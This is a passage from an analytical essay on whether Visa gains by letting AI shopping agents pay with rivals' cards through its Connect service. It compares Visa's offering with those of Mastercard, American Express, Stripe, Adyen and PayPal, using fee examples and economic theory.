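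In December 2025, Visa expected millions of consumers to be completing purchases with AI agents by the end of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Prepares Merchants for AI at the Checkout*. McInerney's remarks since September make this forecast look optimistic, but they don't rule it out. If five million people each made one agent purchase a month with a Visa card, the total would be 60 million purchases a year, or about 0.02% of Visa's transactions, which McInerney could still truthfully call very small. With less than a month left in 2026, Visa hasn't said how many people have let an agent buy anything.

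## Why a card network would carry its rivals' cards

Visa pays banks, merchants and other partners to increase spending on its cards, yet it also helps AI agents pay with a Mastercard. The simplest explanation is that Connect comes from the part of Visa that sells payment software, which has long handled rivals' cards. The only executive Visa quoted in its April announcement was Andrew Torre, its president of value-added services. Value-added services are what Visa sells besides its card network, such as gateways, fraud checks, consulting and marketing.

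That explains where Connect came from, but not whether carrying rivals' cards is in Visa's interest. The argument that it is has five premises:

1. Agent platforms and merchants prefer one connection that takes every card.
2. A Visa-only connection would therefore lose to an open one.
3. Visa earns service fees even when the card is not its own.
4. Running the connection protects Visa's cards from being passed over.
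5. These gains exceed the help that Connect gives to rivals.

Visa has publicly argued for a single connection and tells investors it can earn money from non-Visa cards. The other three premises are inferences from economics and Visa's behavior.

### The demand for a single connection

In April, Visa argued that businesses need a simple way to start with agent payments and that a wider choice of cards makes these payments easier for everyone to adopt. McKee's report (S&P Global, 2026) also describes the single integration as a way to reduce complexity. Neither source is independent evidence of what customers want, because Visa is selling the product and licensed the report.

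Demand for some of Visa's other products is better evidence. Unified Checkout, which handles several payment types through one integration, launched worldwide in March 2026. McInerney told investors in July that more than 4,500 sellers and acquirers had enabled it, according to Visa's transcript. Some may hardly use it, but they evidently saw some value in not building each payment type separately. Visa's clients also seem willing to buy fraud checks that cover several networks. Kearing (2026) reports in *Visa’s Services Grow Over 20% as Company Pushes Beyond Payments* that Visa started scoring non-Visa transactions for fraud in a pilot with a client in the United Arab Emirates. The service has since grown to almost 400 million transactions.

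Shops probably prefer a single connection most strongly while agents buy little. A shop that gets a handful of orders a month from agents can't justify a separate project for each card network, but it also doesn't want to turn away buyers who have the wrong card. If agents placed a tenth of its orders, the shop might want two connections so that it could keep selling when one failed and bargain over the price.

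### Whether a Visa-only connection would lose

Visa could lose more than the sales it refused if it left out other networks' cards. *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2003), by Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, explains why by studying businesses that need two groups of customers at once. A card network needs cardholders and merchants, and each group gets more out of the network when the other is larger.

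Connect has the same problem with agent platforms and merchants. Suppose half of an assistant's users have saved a Visa card and the other half have only other networks' cards. A Visa-only connection could complete orders only for the first half. Merchants would then have less reason to join, and with fewer merchants, agent platforms would have less reason to join too. The connection could end up with far less than half of the business.

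Rochet and Tirole's theory also suggests who might pay for Connect. In a two-sided market, how a business splits its price between the two groups matters as well as the total, and charging one group very little can make sense. Card networks split the price through interchange, a fee the acquirer generally pays the issuer on each purchase. Visa (2025) says in its annual report that interchange helps balance the costs and benefits for cardholders and sellers. Visa could similarly charge agent platforms little for Connect and recover its costs from merchants.

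Economic research on converters, which are adapters that let users of one system deal with another, seems to point the other way. Connect is a converter in this sense, because it turns an agent's payment request into whatever form the card's network expects. In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces* (1992), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner found that a company that alone supplies one of the systems may gain by making conversion costly. If conversion is poor, people who want to reach that company's users have to join its system.

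This reasoning would justify refusing to build a converter for Mastercard only if nobody else could build one. Online shops already take Mastercard, and Stripe, Adyen and other payment companies can pass on an agent's Mastercard payment. If Visa refused, it would lose the business to them without isolating Mastercard.

The incentive that Farrell and Saloner describe could still return in a weaker form. Visa now runs the converter, so it could accept Mastercard payments but give them fewer features than Visa payments. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether Visa had withheld those features or just not finished building them. Visa documents its own cards much more fully, which is consistent with such a strategy but also has innocent explanations.

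The best evidence against the second premise is that Visa already has customers for a direct, Visa-only connection to Visa Intelligent Commerce. In July, McInerney said Visa was using the service to enable payments with Visa tokens across Meta's Facebook and Instagram, and he described a separate partnership with OpenAI. Companies as large as Meta and OpenAI can build separate connections to Visa and Mastercard.

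So a Visa-only connection would lose out mainly among businesses that want someone else to handle the connecting. This claim is much narrower than the original premise, but it is enough to explain why Connect carries rivals' cards, because those businesses are its intended customers.

### Visa's services revenue

Visa can earn money from cards that don't carry its brand. When it acts as a gateway and routes a payment to another network, it may earn "data processing revenue", according to its annual report. Visa also lists access to "other card schemes" as part of its strategy for value-added services.

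Connect is one of several Visa products that work with other networks. Visa DPS processes payments on several networks for card issuers. Visa's Verifi helps sellers prevent and resolve disputes on any network. Visa Direct, which sends money to people and businesses, uses more than 60 card and wallet networks. Visa calls this approach a "network of networks," in which a client connects once to Visa, and Visa can move the money even if another network starts or completes the payment.

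Value-added services have become a large part of Visa's business. Hobart-Williams reports that Visa's revenue was nearly $46 billion in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, and *Visa Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* (Ryder, 2026) puts services revenue for the year at $14 billion. Services revenue grew by 30% from the year before, after adjusting for exchange rates, while spending on Visa cards grew by 9%. In the quarter to March, services brought in $3.3 billion, or 30% of net revenue, according to Visa's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Visa expects services to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage in fiscal 2027.

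Visa wants this shift to continue. At Visa's 2025 investor day, McInerney said the company was "unbundling" its technology to sell the parts to more kinds of customers, according to Payments Dive. TD Cowen analysts noted a goal, with no date, of getting half of Visa's revenue from services and new kinds of payment. Visa would have a smaller market for those parts if it sold them only for use with Visa cards.

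But these totals are a poor measure of Connect. In July, Visa attributed the growth in services partly to marketing work for the football World Cup, higher prices and its purchase of Prisma, an Argentine payment processor. Connect most likely belongs to "acceptance", the category for merchants' payment software. In March 2025, an analyst put acceptance at 28% of services revenue, according to Thomson StreetEvents' *Visa Inc at Bank of America Electronic Payments Symposium Summary*. If that share still held, acceptance would have brought in about $3.9 billion in fiscal 2026, less than a tenth of Visa's revenue. The share has probably fallen, because Visa's advisory and marketing services have grown faster. Some acceptance revenue comes from products that work only with Visa cards.

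It is also uncertain whether Visa charges for Connect, since it hasn't published a price. It may offer the service free at first to attract customers, as it did with its tokens. According to Kearing, Torre said that Visa began charging for tokens in April 2026 after years of giving them away. Visa announced Connect the same month.

### Fees on a $100 purchase

Suppose an agent buys something for $100, and compare what Visa receives if the buyer pays with a Visa card or a Mastercard, through Connect or through a rival's connection. Three fees matter:

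- Interchange goes to the bank that issued the card. Visa and Mastercard publish US schedules, in which the rate depends on the card, the merchant and the type of purchase. The example assumes $2.00, a round figure for a consumer credit card used online.
- The network fee goes to Visa or Mastercard, which charge both issuers and acquirers. The example assumes 20 cents for either network.
- The gateway fee goes to whoever runs the connection. Authorize.net, another gateway that Visa owns, has advertised 10 cents per payment plus a monthly charge. The example assumes 10 cents for both Connect and its rival.

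The figure of 20 cents comes from Visa's accounts. In the quarter to March 2026, Visa had net revenue of $11.2 billion, or $7.9 billion without value-added services. Cardholders spent $3.7 trillion, so the $7.9 billion works out to about 21 cents per $100. This is an average over credit and debit purchases, at home and abroad, after Visa has paid incentives to its clients, so the fee on a particular purchase could be quite different.

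| $100 purchase | Interchange | Network fee | Gateway fee | Visa's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa card through Connect | $2.00 to the issuer | $0.20 to Visa | $0.10 to Visa | $0.30 |
| Visa card through a rival | $2.00 to the issuer | $0.20 to Visa | $0.10 to the rival | $0.20 |
| Mastercard through Connect | $2.00 to the issuer | $0.20 to Mastercard | $0.10 to Visa | $0.10 |
| Mastercard through a rival | $2.00 to the issuer | $0.20 to Mastercard | $0.10 to the rival | Nothing |

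Interchange is by far the largest fee, but Visa gets none of it, even on its own cards. Visa earns 10 cents for running the connection, whichever card the buyer uses, and 20 cents for a purchase on a Visa card, even if a rival runs the connection. With these figures, Visa would rather have a Visa card go through a rival's connection than a Mastercard go through Connect.

Some countries' rules let processors handle Visa card payments without using Visa's network. Visa may still earn what it calls service revenue on those payments, though not data processing revenue, so it doesn't need Connect to collect fees on its own cards. It gains mainly the service fees from an open connection, plus any influence over which card the buyer uses.

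The balance between the two fees could change if agents shop differently from people. McInerney expects agents to split purchases into several transactions to get better prices or timing. If an agent split the $100 purchase into four payments of $25, a flat gateway fee would bring in 40 cents instead of 10, while a percentage network fee would still bring in 20 cents. Visa's actual network fees combine percentages with per-transaction charges, so they would also rise somewhat. A flat 10-cent fee would make no sense for a one-cent database query, and McInerney has said that Visa will need new rules and prices for such small purchases.

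Even on generous assumptions, service fees from Connect would be small for a company of Visa's size. At 10 cents per purchase, Connect would have to handle 1.4 billion purchases a year to add 1% to Visa's services revenue, equivalent to one in every 200 transactions Visa processed in fiscal 2026. Connect probably handles far fewer while agents buy so little.

### Keeping Visa cards in use

In the example, Visa loses 20 cents whenever an agent pays with a Mastercard instead of a Visa card, twice what it earns by running the connection. Preventing those losses might be a better reason to build Connect than earning the service fees.

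Visa's executives haven't given this reason in public. In April, McInerney said that people would prefer their agents to pay with cards and that merchants wanted this too. He listed the advantages of Visa cards, including wide acceptance, protection when something goes wrong, and rewards, and several times compared the cards with stablecoins. He didn't discuss the risk that agents would choose Mastercard. When he said in July that Visa's role was "not to pick winners", he was talking about stablecoins rather than rival card networks.

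Agents could make it much easier to avoid a particular card. Rochet and Tirole point out that when buyers carry cards from several networks, a merchant can refuse the more expensive one without losing the sale. People often use the same card out of habit, and few shops want to argue about it at the checkout. An agent could compare rewards and merchant fees for every purchase and switch cards without awkwardness.

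Suppose a rival ran the connection and made Mastercard the default for everyone who had saved both a Visa card and a Mastercard, perhaps because Mastercard paid it to. Visa would lose purchases even though no cardholder had decided to stop using her Visa card. If Visa ran the connection, it could prevent this by letting the buyer choose, without favoring its own cards.

But Connect is at best a partial defense against Mastercard. It can protect Visa only on purchases that go through it, and even then the buyer or the agent platform may have chosen a card before Connect receives the order. Visa also has other ways to keep its cards in use, including the incentives it pays to banks and merchants.

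The argument is stronger for payments that don't use a card, because Visa and Mastercard both want purchases to stay on cards. If a merchant's card connection fails for half of the agents that try it, the merchant has a good reason to add stablecoins or bank transfers, which could then compete with both networks. Carrying Mastercard payments makes cards more useful to agents, and Visa gets a share of the resulting purchases. This explanation fits what McInerney has said much better than a defense against Mastercard does. It would also explain why Visa's April promise covered other networks' cards but not other ways to pay.

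Connect could also help Visa cards by getting more merchants to use tokens. According to Kearing, about 60% of Visa's online transactions use tokens, and Torre wants to reach 100%. He said tokens raise approval rates by about 5% and reduce fraud by about 35%. If an agent responds to a declined payment by trying the next card on its list, a higher approval rate would keep some of those purchases on Visa. But Visa could get this benefit from any connection that used its tokens, including a rival's.

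### When openness pays

Nobody outside Visa knows whether Connect's benefits exceed the help it gives to rivals, and Visa hasn't published an estimate. But it is possible to work out what would have to be true. Whether its connection is open or Visa-only, Visa earns a network fee on every Visa card purchase and a margin on every purchase that goes through its own connection. If one profit is subtracted from the other, openness pays when:

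*m* × *E* > *n* × *L* + *C*

- *E* is the number of extra purchases that go through Visa's connection because it takes every card.
- *m* is Visa's margin on connecting one purchase, after the cost of handling it.
- *L* is the number of purchases that move from Visa cards to other cards because the connection is open.
- *n* is Visa's network fee on one purchase. (Handling one more payment costs the network very little, so the formula ignores that cost.)
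- *C* is the extra cost of supporting other networks.

The margin *m* should be well below the gateway fee of 10 cents, because a gateway must maintain connections to many processors and help customers when something breaks. In April, an analyst asked how profitable Visa's services were compared with its network. Chris Suh, Visa's chief financial officer, replied only that margins varied between services and that Visa had preserved its overall margin while services grew.

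Suppose agents make 1,000 purchases of $100 each, of which a Visa-only connection would handle 100 and an open one would handle 400. Suppose also that Visa keeps 4 cents of each gateway fee. The 300 extra purchases then earn Visa $12. Ignoring *C* for now, Visa breaks even if 60 purchases move from Visa cards to other cards, because it loses a 20-cent network fee on each. With these figures, the break-even point is one lost Visa card purchase for every five extra purchases Visa connects.

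Visa seems unlikely to lose 60 purchases. The buyers most likely to switch have both kinds of card and would have had to use Visa on a Visa-only connection. That connection handled only 100 purchases in the example, so more than half of those purchases would have to move to other networks' cards. *C* is probably modest too, because Visa had already built much of the software for storing other networks' cards and obtaining their tokens.

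The long-term result is more doubtful. If Connect helped make agent payments common, Mastercard would benefit from that growth without paying for the software. Banks might also see less reason to choose Visa for new cards if agents could use a Mastercard just as easily. Visa could underestimate these losses because they would appear as fewer Visa cards rather than as purchases switched at checkout.

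The case for openness depends heavily on the price of Connect. If Visa gave the service away, *m* would be zero or less, and openness would be profitable only if *L* were negative. Connect would have to keep enough purchases from moving off Visa cards to cover Visa's costs. The case would then depend entirely on Connect protecting Visa's cards, which is the premise with the least evidence.

The premises are also in tension. If businesses can easily change connections, a Visa-only connection would lose customers, but so would one biased toward Visa's cards, so Visa would have little influence over card choice. If businesses can't easily change, Visa could influence which card they use, but it could probably also have kept more of them on a Visa-only connection.

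A merchant or agent platform can compare several connections before picking one, but leaving later is much harder. Visa therefore has a strong reason to be open to other networks while it is attracting customers and a weaker one once they depend on it. There is no evidence that Visa plans to become less even-handed, and competition authorities might object if it did. Still, customers would be sensible to get Visa's promises about other networks in writing before they connect.

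A published price for Connect would reveal more about Visa's motives than its executives have. An ordinary gateway fee, the same for every card, would suggest that Visa mainly wants to sell a service. If Connect stayed free for years, Visa would more likely want influence over how agents pay, although it might be charging merchants instead of agent platforms. A lower fee for Visa cards than for Mastercards would be the clearest sign that Visa was using Connect to promote its own cards.

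## How Mastercard, American Express and payment processors compete

Visa can charge for openness only if customers can't easily get it elsewhere. Mastercard has built many of the same services for agent payments. Both companies announced their programs in April 2025, and by October each had a separate framework for purchases by agents (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). Payment processors such as Stripe and Adyen, which handle card payments for merchants, accepted all the major card brands long before shopping agents existed. American Express instead offers to cover the cost when an agent buys the wrong thing.

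### A purchase with Mastercard Agent Pay

Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025. Agent Pay introduced the "agentic token", a network token for AI agents, developed from the tokens Mastercard already used for phone payments and stored cards. An agent has to register with Mastercard before it can pay with one. The tokens let the issuer and the shop see that an agent made the purchase.

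According to *Mastercard Agent Pay Explained*, a guide by the payment technology vendor Eco, Agent Pay ties each token to one agent's identity. Eco writes that Citi and US Bank customers joined a pilot in September 2025 and that Mastercard finished extending Agent Pay to all its US cardholders that November. In its review of the second quarter of 2026, Mastercard referred to live agent purchases around the world. Agents still place very few orders, though, so cardholder access is a poor measure of use.

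In October 2025, Mastercard published a framework for merchants. Its chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez (2025), in *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, describes a version that asks almost nothing of the shop. If the woman buying running shoes lets an agent use her Mastercard, the purchase should go roughly like this:

1. The company that runs the agent registers it with Mastercard, which verifies it and lets it use agentic tokens.
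2. The agent visits the shop's website and signs its requests. The shop's content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that stands between a website and its visitors, checks the signature and lets the agent in.
3. The agent fills in the shop's usual payment form. In the card fields it enters a "Dynamic Token Verification Code", which is an agentic token in a format that fits those fields.
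4. The shop's gateway and acquirer pass the payment to Mastercard like any other, and the issuer approves or declines it.

The shop doesn't have to write any software if its content delivery network supports the signatures. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses the same signing method, so the two networks differ little in how a shop recognizes an agent.

The third step is awkward for Visa. Most shops already accept Visa, Mastercard and often American Express through the same ordinary payment form. If each network gives agents a token that fits this form, shops can take agents' payments from all of them without buying Connect or a similar product.

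But an agent that fills in a form has to navigate a page designed for people, and the form has no field for what the buyer allowed. Form-filling also doesn't put the shop's goods inside an AI assistant. For shops that want a closer connection, Mastercard defined a standard set of data that an agent can send, including the contents of the cart, the buyer's spending limit and how long her permission lasts. An agent can also identify a returning customer so she keeps her loyalty benefits.

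Fourez says this data can travel through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), the Model Context Protocol or Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents communicate with one another. Mastercard was therefore promoting compatibility with other companies' protocols six months before Visa announced Connect.

### Mastercard's proof of what the buyer allowed

Mastercard's method for proving what a buyer authorized is Verifiable Intent, which it contributed to the FIDO Alliance. *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product* (Fourez, 2026) introduced it in March as an open specification that links the buyer's identity, instructions and resulting purchase in one record.

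The record consists of signed credentials layered in the order of credential provider, user and agent, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. The provider vouches for the user, who delegates a task to the agent, which then acts on it. Anyone who receives the record can trace the purchase back to the person who permitted it. The record also ties the payment to the checkout the user approved, so an agent couldn't apply permission for one order to a different one.

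The credentials use a format called SD-JWT, which lets the holder reveal some fields of the record and hide others without breaking the signature. The signature covers a hash of each field, a code computed from the field's value, instead of the field itself. To reveal a field, the holder supplies the original value, and the recipient checks that it produces the same hash. The buyer's bank could then check the amount and the payee without seeing item details such as her shoe size.

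Software must check the limits on amount, payee and merchant when the agent pays. The product's name, brand, color and size are included only for information, so the check would miss a wrong color or size, as Visa's price checks would. Mastercard's record would still preserve good evidence of the mistake.

The larger difference is where the evidence is kept. In Visa's pilot, Visa stores the purchase instruction and the agent platform holds a reference number, whereas with Verifiable Intent a shop or bank can check the signed record itself. Fourez also says Verifiable Intent should work with other payment networks. Mastercard's design is more open on this point than the one in Visa's pilot guide, because a Visa card payment could in principle carry a Verifiable Intent record.

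Visa's central record also has advantages. If the buyer changes her mind, the platform can update the instruction in one place. A signed permission still looks valid until it expires, so someone has to keep a list of canceled permissions and everyone else has to check it. Tracking a budget across several shops requires a shared record too.

Adyen, Checkout.com, Worldpay and Fiserv all praised Verifiable Intent in Mastercard's announcement. Such praise commits them to little, but Fiserv, a large processor, also said that it was integrating with Agent Pay.

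### Mastercard's openness to rival cards and outside vaults

Agent Pay is for Mastercard's own cards, just as the direct route to Visa Intelligent Commerce supports only Visa credentials. Connect should therefore be compared with whatever else Mastercard offers merchants and agent platforms.

Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines on 10 June to handle frequent, small payments between pieces of software, some worth a fraction of a cent (Mastercard, 2026). In Mastercard's example, someone opening a flower shop tells an agent to build her website within a budget, and the agent buys the domain name, hosting and images from different providers. Mastercard identifies each agent, enforces the spending limits and guarantees settlement through cards, bank accounts or stablecoins.

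That covers more payment types than Visa promised for Connect, which was limited to cards. But Mastercard didn't say that an agent could use another network's card. Its term "multi-rail", like Visa's "network-agnostic", could cover more than the company has committed to.

Agent Pay for Machines is also likely to support competing protocols. In the same announcement, Tempo said it was working with Mastercard on compatibility with the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), and Coinbase talked about combining card networks with standards such as x402. Of the two, Visa has named only MPP for Connect.

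Mastercard Merchant Cloud, the company's payment software for merchants, is more similar to Connect. Maria Parpou, who runs it, said the software would connect merchants to Agent Pay for Machines and help them "accept and orchestrate" payments by agents. Mastercard has long run a gateway that accepts Visa and other brands in ordinary online sales, much as Visa's Cybersource accepts Mastercard, so it has the basic technology to pass on an agent's Visa payment. Mastercard has not said in its announcements about agents whether it does this, or with which features.

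Basis Theory, an independent company that stores and tokenizes card details, supports Verifiable Intent and Agent Pay for Machines. Its chief technology officer described combining the company's tokenization with Mastercard's network. Like VGS's partnership with Visa, this is good evidence that an outside vault can take part in Mastercard's agent payments. It doesn't show whether cards stored in an outside vault are treated the same as cards stored with Mastercard.

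Mastercard is at least as open as Visa on protocols, and neither company has shown publicly how outside token vaults work, so openness alone doesn't set Visa apart from Mastercard. Visa stands out for explicitly promising that agents can pay with other networks' cards through its service. Processors have offered that in ordinary online payments for years, so the promise distinguishes Visa from Mastercard more than from Stripe.

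### American Express's cover for agents' mistakes

American Express announced its own tools for agents on 14 April 2026, six days after Visa announced Connect. According to The Paypers, its developer kit has five parts, which register the agent, enable a customer's card for agent purchases, record what the customer wants to buy, supply a tokenized card, and pass on information about the cart. The kit is for American Express cards, so most of it corresponds to Agent Pay and Visa Intelligent Commerce rather than to Connect.

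The promise to protect customers when a registered agent makes a mistaken purchase is unusual. Fortune (2026) reported the promise and noted that few people had adopted agentic commerce so far, which presumably keeps the likely cost down.

American Express' *The next generation of commerce* sets several conditions:

- The card must be a US credit card issued by one of two American Express companies. A card that another bank issues on the American Express network doesn't appear to qualify.
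- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
- American Express must have received the customer's authenticated purchase intent from the agent.
- The purchase must have deviated from that intent.
- The customer must first have started a return with the merchant, where a return is possible.

Eligible charges include the full price and other reasonable costs that the customer incurred directly. If she authenticated a request for black shoes in size 10.5 and the agent bought white ones in size 9, she should have a good claim once she has tried to return them.

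The case is harder if the agent misunderstood her from the start. Suppose she asked for size 10.5, the agent wrote down 9.5, and she approved the request without noticing. The purchase would match the intent that American Express received, so she might get nothing. The protection covers agents that depart from a recorded instruction, but it may not cover agents that record the instruction incorrectly.

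American Express can make such a promise more easily than Visa or Mastercard because it issues the eligible cards itself. It has the relationship with the customer and can decide alone to bear the loss. Visa would have to pay for mistakes itself or write a rule dividing the cost among thousands of banks and merchants.

The conditions also create a problem for Connect. A buyer who pays with her American Express card through Connect would have this protection only if her agent used American Express's kit and sent American Express her authenticated intent. An agent platform connected only to Visa's service would apparently fail both conditions, unless Visa arranged to meet them on the platform's behalf. The payment could still go through, but the buyer would lose a benefit she thought came with her card, so Connect would support American Express cards without offering equal terms.

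### Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and other processors

Stripe helped write two of the three outside protocols that Visa named for Connect, ACP (with OpenAI) and MPP (with Tempo), but it also competes with Visa for the same customers. In December 2025, four months before Visa announced Connect, Stripe launched its Agentic Commerce Suite, which lets a merchant share its catalog with several AI assistants and take orders from them through one integration.

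These two roles give Stripe mixed incentives when a company like Visa adopts its protocols. A protocol becomes more useful as more shops and assistants support it, so Stripe gains when Visa brings in merchants that Stripe doesn't serve. But Stripe earns processing fees only when those merchants use Stripe. Under ACP, the shop chooses its payment provider, so it could receive an order in a protocol that Stripe helped write and have Visa's software handle the payment.

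MPP gives Stripe more protection through the card route that requires a Stripe account. So the two companies have agreed on how software requests a payment, but they compete over who processes it.

Visa also has a reason not to compete too hard with Stripe. Visa already earns fees when Stripe's merchants accept its cards, so winning one of those merchants from Stripe would add only the smaller gateway fee.

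Stripe could compete for the buyer as well as the merchant. Its Link wallet saves a shopper's card for use at many shops, and Eco compares Agent Pay with a version of Link for agents. If buyers let agents use the cards saved in Link, Stripe would have some influence over which card came first.

Adyen processes cards from all the major networks but has no card network of its own to favor. It already builds checkout sessions for agents that use the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), and it supports both of Mastercard's newer products. When Mastercard launched its service for payments between machines, Karan Katyal, Adyen's head of agentic commerce, said such payments were still in their early stages.

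PayPal reaches buyers through a wallet that can hold cards from several networks. Mastercard (2025) announced in October that Agent Pay would become part of the wallet, so that agents could complete purchases for PayPal users. EMARKETER's *PayPal taps Mastercard, OpenAI to establish agentic commerce dominance* adds that PayPal would pilot Mastercard's framework for merchants and let ChatGPT users check out with PayPal inside the chat. OpenAI has since scaled back its in-chat checkout, so the ChatGPT plan may have changed.

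Some smaller competitors describe their services in nearly the same terms as Visa. Checkout.com says that it helps merchants across "schemes [card networks], platforms and protocols". Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore, offers merchants access to leading agent platforms through "one simple integration". Both statements come from Mastercard's announcements, so Mastercard is evidently willing to promote companies that also connect agents to its rivals' cards.

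### The services compared

The table applies the three questions to each service. Cells with three answers give them in the order compatibility, equal terms and independence. "Unclear" means the answer can't be determined from the announcements and guides already mentioned, though it may be in the company's other manuals.

| Service | Other networks' cards | Other companies' protocols | Cards stored elsewhere |
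|---|---|---|---|
| Visa: Connect | Promised; unclear; yes | Yes, by Visa's account; unclear; unclear | Promised; unclear; unclear |
| Mastercard: Agent Pay | No | Yes; unclear; no, since agents must register with Mastercard | Probably; unclear; unclear |
| Mastercard: Agent Pay for Machines | Unclear, though it covers bank accounts and stablecoins | Work under way on MPP; the rest unclear | Unclear |
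| American Express: developer kit | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Stripe | Yes, with no card network of its own to favor | Yes, UCP; unclear; unclear | Unclear |
| Adyen | Yes, with no card network of its own to favor | Yes, UCP; the rest unclear | Unclear |
| PayPal | Yes, in its wallet; unclear; yes | Unclear, apart from a pilot of Mastercard's framework | Unclear |

Payment processors have the most convincing claim to be neutral between card networks. Adyen, for example, has no cards of its own to favor. Processors have other interests to protect, such as Stripe's processing fees and PayPal's wallet, but these give them less reason to treat a Mastercard worse than a Visa card.

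The last column has the most gaps, so an agent platform that already stores thousands of cards should ask every provider the questions it would ask Visa, such as who requests the network tokens and whether the platform can take the card numbers with it if it leaves.

### Deals with AI companies

OpenAI has agreements with at least four payment companies. It wrote ACP with Stripe, and by the autumn of 2025 it had agreed to put PayPal's checkout into ChatGPT. Visa's agreement followed on 10 June 2026, the day Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines.

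Riley (2026) reports in *Visa partners with OpenAI to let AI agents make payments for users* that OpenAI will build Visa's payment tools into its products. Users will be able to set spending caps, restrict the kinds of merchant, and require approval for some purchases. Visa will also handle refunds and chargebacks (the return of a disputed card payment to the buyer). A Visa executive said the result might eventually feel like Apple Pay or Shop Pay.

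The deal also covers businesses. According to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026), the companies will explore uses for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Riley writes that Codex agents could eventually buy computing services for themselves, within limits the user sets. But neither company gave a launch date or explained exactly what consumers would see.

Mastercard had its own deal with OpenAI less than five months later. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, describes a broad partnership that includes Agent Pay and "goes well beyond" it in PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026). Given this deal, Visa almost certainly did not have an exclusive right to card payments in OpenAI's products. Either company could still have obtained a narrower advantage, such as a better position on the payment screen or early access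 to a feature.

Meta uses Visa tokens for payments on Facebook and Instagram. It isn't publicly clear whether this restricts Mastercard, but a restriction would be surprising because Meta has long accepted other brands' cards from advertisers and shoppers.

Mastercard's first large AI partner was Microsoft. They planned to combine Mastercard's payment services with Microsoft's tools for building agents, including Copilot Studio. Mastercard also worked with IBM on business purchasing and with Google on Verifiable Intent. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Pushes Agentic Pay Global Ahead of Holiday Season* describes Mastercard's Agent Toolkit, which helps Anthropic's Claude and GitHub Copilot read Mastercard's technical documents but isn't a payment deal.

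None of these deals appears to be exclusive. Some retailers do have exclusive card deals, such as Costco, whose American warehouses take Visa credit cards but not Mastercard ones, but Costco's customers are members who can plan which card to bring. An AI company that wants hundreds of millions of users to start paying through an assistant would gain little by rejecting cards that many of them already have. A network that wants an advantage is more likely to pay for a favorable position than for the exclusion of its rivals.

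The deals with OpenAI also fit the idea that the largest AI companies don't need Connect. Visa described its deal as part of Visa Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard's includes Agent Pay, so OpenAI seems to be working with each network separately.

### Whose card is the default

Most people who let an agent pay will probably save one card and forget about it. The company behind that card can then collect fees for years, so being the default card may be worth more than providing the connection that carries the payment.

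Mastercard says publicly that it wants agents to use tokenized versions of the cards consumers have already chosen, with the same rewards and controls, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). McInerney has made a similar case for Visa, and both networks want purchases to stay on cards.

Mastercard hasn't always left the choice entirely to the buyer. When it announced Agent Pay, it described an agent that could "recommend the best way to pay", and its example was a Mastercard product. An agent that handles every purchase could easily turn such a recommendation into a default.

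The party that stores and displays the buyer's cards, such as the agent platform or a wallet like PayPal, usually has the most control. Before AI agents existed, PayPal used this control to encourage customers to pay from their bank accounts, which cost PayPal less than cards did. In 2016, it agreed to stop steering Visa cardholders toward bank transfers in a deal that also gave it more certainty about Visa's fees. It made a similar agreement with Mastercard soon afterward. Agent platforms could bargain with the networks in the same way if they grow large enough.

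When Visa and Mastercard compete for agent payments, Visa's openness mainly helps Mastercard. Connect accepts Mastercard cards, so a Mastercard user has no reason to switch. Mastercard keeps the customer and the larger network fee, while Visa gets the smaller fee for the connection. If Connect took only Visa cards, an agent platform that relied on it would have to ask her for another card, and she might add a Visa card and keep using it.

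Letting buyers use any card helps Visa when they would otherwise not pay by card, but it gives them no reason to choose one card over another. American Express may have a better way to change people's habits, since its promise to cover mistakes gives nervous buyers a reason to prefer its card.

### Whose service connects the agent to the shop

Openness helps Visa most here, because a service that took only Visa cards would be a poor substitute for Stripe or Adyen. But it mostly just matches what they already offer. A shop that uses one of these processors can take agents' orders under its existing contract, so it needs a better reason to choose Connect than Mastercard acceptance.

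Visa may have such a reason to offer, although its announcement doesn't emphasize it. Stripe and Adyen generally want to process a merchant's payments themselves. Visa's gateway software works with many acquirers and processors, and acquirers can offer Connect under their own brands. If Connect works with the same range of companies, a shop that is happy with its bank could add agent payments without moving its card processing. Connect's support for different acquirers would be more useful to such a shop than its support for different token vaults.

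This makes Connect most attractive to processors that are slow to build their own services for agents, and to the merchants who use those processors. It is much less attractive to Stripe's customers or to the largest AI companies. Form-filling agents could also reduce demand among small merchants, since a shop that takes a few agent orders a month might be content to let them use its ordinary checkout page.

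Mastercard gains from this competition even if it has no service as broad as Connect. Agents can pay with its cards through Visa's, Stripe's and Adyen's connections, and each new connection gives them another place to use those cards. The processors' connections do the same for Visa's cards.

### Whose rules settle disputes

Connect's openness changes little about disputes, because the card used determines the dispute rules, whichever company's software starts the payment. Visa's promise to handle chargebacks for OpenAI likewise applies to payments made with Visa credentials.

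The existing rules fit some agent mistakes badly. Suppose again that the agent mistakenly orders white shoes in size 9, and the shop sends exactly those shoes. The shop has done nothing wrong, and neither has the issuer, which approved a payment from a registered agent within the buyer's limit. The networks' rules still generally place the loss on one side or the other, while the company that built the faulty agent may not be a party to the card payment.

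Better records can show what happened without settling who should pay. Ecosyste.ms's copy of the Verifiable Intent description lists dispute resolution as outside the specification's scope. When Mastercard announced Agent Pay, it promised a process to clarify agent purchases that cardholders didn't recognize, which should help when they have forgotten an instruction or never gave one. The promise doesn't include covering purchases that they recognize but don't want.

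Visa's openness to other networks could even make the evidence in a dispute harder to use. If a buyer pays with a Mastercard through Connect, Visa may hold the record of her instruction to the agent, while Mastercard's rules govern the dispute. Her bank would need access to that record and a reason to accept it. A shared format from FIDO or EMVCo would help with both, but each network would still decide who bears the loss.

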